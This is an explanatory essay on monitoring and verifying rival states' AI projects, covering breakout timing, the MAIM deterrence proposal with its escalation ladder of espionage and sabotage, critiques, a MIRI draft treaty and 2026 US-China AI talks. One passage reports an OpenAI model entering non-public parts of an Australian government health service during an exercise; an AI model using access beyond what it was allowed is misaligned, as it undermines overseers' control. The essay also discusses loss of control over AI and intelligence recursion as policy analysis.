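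Good security can make this kind of openness safer. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the laboratory's network allows nothing out except a carefully checked one-kilobyte compliance report each day. Even if a spy could fill every report with stolen data, copying the weights would take a billion days. Without such control over outgoing data, a laboratory could not safely connect any monitoring equipment to its computers.

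That protection works much less well for ideas. A description of a new training method might fit on one page, and a scientist could memorize it. Inspectors who only read a meter are unlikely to learn the method, but those who interview researchers or attend safety reviews may. Those conversations are also the best way to find out whether a project is taking care. Tools now in development may let a laboratory prove how much computing power it has used long before it can prove, without revealing its methods, that it used that power responsibly.

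## What can a state do once it detects a violation?

Suppose Ardenia learns through monitoring that Belmoria is secretly training an AI system it had promised not to build. Knowing this makes Ardenia safer only if it can act before Belmoria finishes.

Arms control experts were concentrating on how to detect violations when Fred Iklé, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published *After Detection—What?* (1961). Iklé pointed out that a government thinking of breaking a treaty also considers what the other side will do if it finds out. If the government expects only protests, even certain detection may not deter it.

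### Detected, but not stopped

Iklé thought that democracies in particular might struggle to respond. A government that has signed a treaty has usually told voters that the treaty makes them safer. To react to a violation, the government may have to admit that the policy has failed and ask for money to rearm, so it is easier to call the evidence inconclusive.

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned submarines. In March 1935 Hitler openly announced conscription and a far larger army, so other states did not need intelligence to detect the violation. Britain protested, but three months later it signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy, including submarines, 35 per cent as large as Britain's.

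When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This test allows for some undetected cheating, as long as it is too minor to matter. An intelligence service that passes the test for a weapon that takes ten years to build could still fail it for one that takes ten weeks.

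In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989. The delay did the United States little harm, because the radar never went into service. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, but Russia had deployed the missile by the time the United States left the treaty in 2019. Detecting the violation did not stop Russia from benefiting from it, though the missile did not give Russia a decisive advantage, and the United States could still develop missiles of its own.

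Shulman and Armstrong feared that states would not get this second chance with AI. They wrote that other states can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any later sanctions. Sanctions work by withholding things a country needs, and a country whose AI systems were rapidly improving its industry and weapons might soon need very little from others.

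### Warning time against breakout time

In effect, Nitze's test requires a state to detect a violation, decide what to do and make its response take effect in less time than the violator needs for breakout.

Say that Belmoria's secret project would take 36 months at the ordinary pace of AI research. Ardenia needs three months to notice it, two to confirm the evidence and choose a response, and four to carry the response out, or nine months in all. If Belmoria uses AI systems to speed up its research, the comparison changes:

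| Pace of Belmoria's research | Time to breakout | Time Ardenia needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 months | 9 months | 27 months to spare |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months to spare |
| Four times as fast | 9 months | 9 months | No margin |
| Ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 9 months | 5.4 months too late |

Ardenia would have enough time if the pace of progress doubled, which is roughly what METR found for Anthropic's models, but not if it increased tenfold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one, to illustrate what could happen if AI systems took over AI research completely.

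In this example, Ardenia gains more from preparing its response in advance than from detecting the project sooner. If it detected the project on the first day, it would still need six months to decide and act, which would be too late if Belmoria's research were more than six times as fast as normal. If detection still took three months but preparation cut the six months to two, Ardenia would need five months in all and could cope with research up to about seven times as fast as normal. With other numbers, faster detection might help more. But governments that plan to rely on intelligence often say much more about collecting it than about what they will do with it.

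A rival may also speed up after the warning arrives, so even an accurate estimate of the time remaining can lead a state to respond too slowly. At the end of the third month, Ardenia discovers Belmoria's project, correctly calculates that 33 months of work remain at the current speed, and sees no need to rush. A month later, Belmoria's AI systems take over the research and make it ten times as fast. The remaining 32 months of work now take just over three, and Belmoria finishes early in the eighth month, before Ardenia's response takes effect.

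The less warning a state has before breakout, the fewer responses it can choose from and the more attractive sabotage becomes. Economic sanctions can take years to hurt, and Ardenia benefits from restarting its own project only if it can still catch up. A cyberattack it has already prepared might work within days.

### Deterring a rival by threatening its project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival try to dominate the world with AI. If the rival succeeded, every other state would be at its mercy, and if it lost control of its AI system, everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

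*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states already deter each other from bidding for AI dominance, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM needs no treaty, only a shared understanding that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions. An attacker would need to know more than that the project exists, and different things at different steps:

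| Step | Examples | What the attacker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | How the project's systems work |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking data centres or their power plants | Which systems the project cannot do without |
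| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants | Where they are, and whether copies of the work exist elsewhere |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI | What the rival could not bear to lose |

The attacker also has to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most alarming sign to be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A data centre doing this could look very much like one used to answer customers' questions.

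They are confident that spies could get inside AI companies. At most of them, they write, an agency would need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. They also advise American companies against trying to secure themselves against the most capable foreign governments. They argue that this would take years, make rivals more likely to attack, and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and ideological leakers.

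This comes closer than anything written before 2022 to saying that spying on AI projects can keep the peace. But that peace depends on fear of attack as well as on reassuring intelligence about the rival. A government leaves its rival's project alone because it can see that the project is not yet dangerous and expects to be able to stop it if that changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it need not depend on spies alone. Inspections would also help it avoid hitting data centres that only run consumer services. They compare such inspections to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which revived Eisenhower's proposal. In time, AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. They intend the standoff to be temporary, with the threat of sabotage giving states a reason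 to adopt better verification in the meantime.

### Would the threat work?

Critics have attacked most of the assumptions behind MAIM. An AI Frontiers essay on the observability problem warned that states could miss a real bid for dominance or attack over an imaginary one. It gave the hypothetical example of American officials misreading a Chinese stockpile of chips. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, objected to treating an intelligence recursion as the trigger. He argued that a recursion would be hard to detect and might leave too little time to react once it had begun, so rivals would have to draw the line at an earlier, more visible stage.

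Drawing the line earlier gives governments more time but weaker evidence. In the example above, Ardenia would have plenty of time if it acted against any large training run, but it would be threatening an industry its rival considers normal. If it waited for clear signs of a recursion, it might have only weeks to act.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate if attacked, so a country that does nothing is safe. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks first to stop a rival from gaining a capability. A government that fears such an attack has reason to hide its project, spread it across more sites or finish it sooner.

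Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear lines, and that states can clarify their limits over time. The Cold War supports this argument up to a point, since American and Soviet leaders often disagreed about what would start a war and still avoided one. But those leaders had decades to work out their limits, and a nuclear attack would have been much easier to recognise than a change in what a data centre was doing.

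*Superintelligence Strategy* also answers the objection that a state could simply protect its project. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction, or insiders and hackers could get in. This is a good argument that no project can be completely safe from attack, but it doesn't show that an attack would achieve much. Bombing a data centre leaves the researchers alive and the methods known, and backup copies of the weights may be in another building. Unless the attacker can find out what survived, it cannot know whether it has delayed the project by weeks or years.

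Hidden sabotage may also fail to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attacker could pass off damage as an ordinary failure. That makes retaliation less likely, but a government that blames its engineers for a failed run has not learned that its rival is willing to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate the escalation ladder clearly because their theory depends on each side knowing that the other is willing to act.

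### Giving intelligence to a treaty body

A group at MIRI that included Aaron Scher and Abecassis took a different approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, ban research that could lead to superintelligence, and let a common technical body track their chips and check how those chips are used.

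Article X deals with violations that these routine checks miss. Members would pass their intelligence services' findings to the technical body, which could combine reports from several countries. It could then follow up with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. A report from Ardenia's lone agent, which could otherwise calm or alarm only one government, could thus lead to an inspection whose results the members would share.

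Because sharing a report can expose its source, the draft requires the technical body to protect members' sources and methods, along with commercial and state secrets. Agencies will probably still find it easier to share a satellite photograph than an agent's report. But even a vague tip could help, because the inspectors only need to know where to look.

The draft acknowledges that covert work might still escape notice. Small research projects are the most likely to, and the draft has to assume that they are too small or too slow to reach superintelligence before someone detects them.

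International inspectors have used national intelligence before. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite photographs of sites that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency showed them to its governing board. The evidence persuaded the board to demand access. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

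The arrangement had worked as Article X is supposed to, but Iklé's question was still unanswered. The American government considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994 but negotiated a freeze instead. That agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Detection had given other governments thirteen years to respond before the test, while under an AI treaty they might have a few months.

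The MIRI draft tries to set out in advance how member states would respond to a violation. They could begin with measures such as trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, resort to sabotage or military force. The draft therefore keeps the threat behind MAIM, but inspections and milder penalties would normally come first.

### The same report, as reassurance or as a target list

Suppose an agent sends Ardenia the location of Belmoria's main data centre, a plan of its cooling system and proof that Belmoria has stopped training new models. Under an agreement, Ardenia can use the location to send inspectors, and the proof gives it a reason to keep its own promises. Under MAIM, the proof may persuade Ardenia not to attack now, but the location and the plan make a later attack easier, so Belmoria has good reason to worry about what Ardenia knows even if the report shows that Belmoria is behaving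 well.

Analysts' mistakes also have different consequences under the two arrangements. If ten of 200 large data centres are running forbidden projects, and analysts identify 90 per cent of those ten but wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the other 190, they will raise the alarm about nine guilty sites and nineteen innocent ones. About two-thirds of their alarms will be false. If an alarm leads to an inspection, the owners of the nineteen innocent sites lose some time and privacy. If it leads to sabotage, Ardenia will have attacked nineteen harmless businesses, and Belmoria may reasonably conclude that restraint doesn't protect it.

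An inspection regime can lose its calming effect if the host thinks the findings will be used to choose bombing targets. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspected for years. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attacks, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. The attackers had extensive intelligence of their own, so they may not have needed anything from the inspectors. But a government deciding whether to open its AI projects to inspection will remember that inspected sites in Iran were bombed.

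This is a serious difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to use MAIM as a route to inspections. The threat that might persuade a state to accept inspectors also gives it more to lose by being open.

### When assurance matters more than punishment

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think governments may need fewer threats to keep them from racing than MAIM assumes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the belief that usually motivates calls for a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous even for the leading country. Its rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of its own AI system, and the power it gained could undermine democracy at home.

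On this view, the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would race only because it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. Monitoring would then serve mainly to assure each government that the other is holding back.

A small example shows how much assurance that might take. Ardenia values mutual restraint at 10, racing while Belmoria holds back at 8, and a race between both at 4. Holding back while Belmoria races is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that Belmoria will hold back, Ardenia should do the same when:

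10*p* > 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is more than two-thirds, so a spy's report that raised Ardenia's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent would keep it out of the race without any threat of punishment.

With enough warning time, a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back. If Ardenia could detect a Belmorian project early enough to protect itself, its payoff from being cheated might be 3 instead of 0. Ardenia would then hold back as long as it thought the chance that Belmoria was also holding back was above one-third.

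If Ardenia instead values winning the race alone at 12, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and assurance is not enough to keep Ardenia out of the race. Belmoria would have to threaten a penalty worth more than 2, or a larger one if Belmoria might fail to notice the violation. Hendrycks and colleagues have this case in mind. They expect that some officials would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind a rival, and that states will abandon treaties that have no force behind them.

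The disagreement is largely about what governments believe. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong if leaders understand the dangers it describes, since few would want to win a race that might kill them, but it is weaker if leaders think their own engineers can keep the risk low. Ardenia's spies could find out how dangerous Belmoria's leaders think superintelligence is, which would help Ardenia decide whether it needs to reassure or deter them.

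### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced any arrangement for monitoring each other's projects. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

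The two governments agreed to create a channel for such alerts after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. They also planned a dialogue on AI in November and a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the official statements, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

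Bessent described the plans in more detail in November. The two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and warn each other about serious incidents. The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government has promised to refrain from building anything, so there is little to verify.

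An alert channel could still keep a false alarm from becoming a crisis. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an American model did the same to a Chinese military network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. A prompt explanation could help, but their own intelligence might be the only way to check whether it was true.

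EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that unless the governments agree on these points, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

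Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without reading it, and even an inspector in the room might not be able to tell.

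On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The tasks announced so far are mostly domestic, although Clayton's intelligence post might suggest that the task force will watch foreign AI projects. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) lists coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead, reviewing existing law and considering what Congress might do. The task force will also consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have.

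Clayton can learn about Chinese AI without the task force, because the director of national intelligence already oversees the American spy agencies. It is less clear what the government would do with their reports. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who believes that could treat even good news about a rival as a reason to press on.
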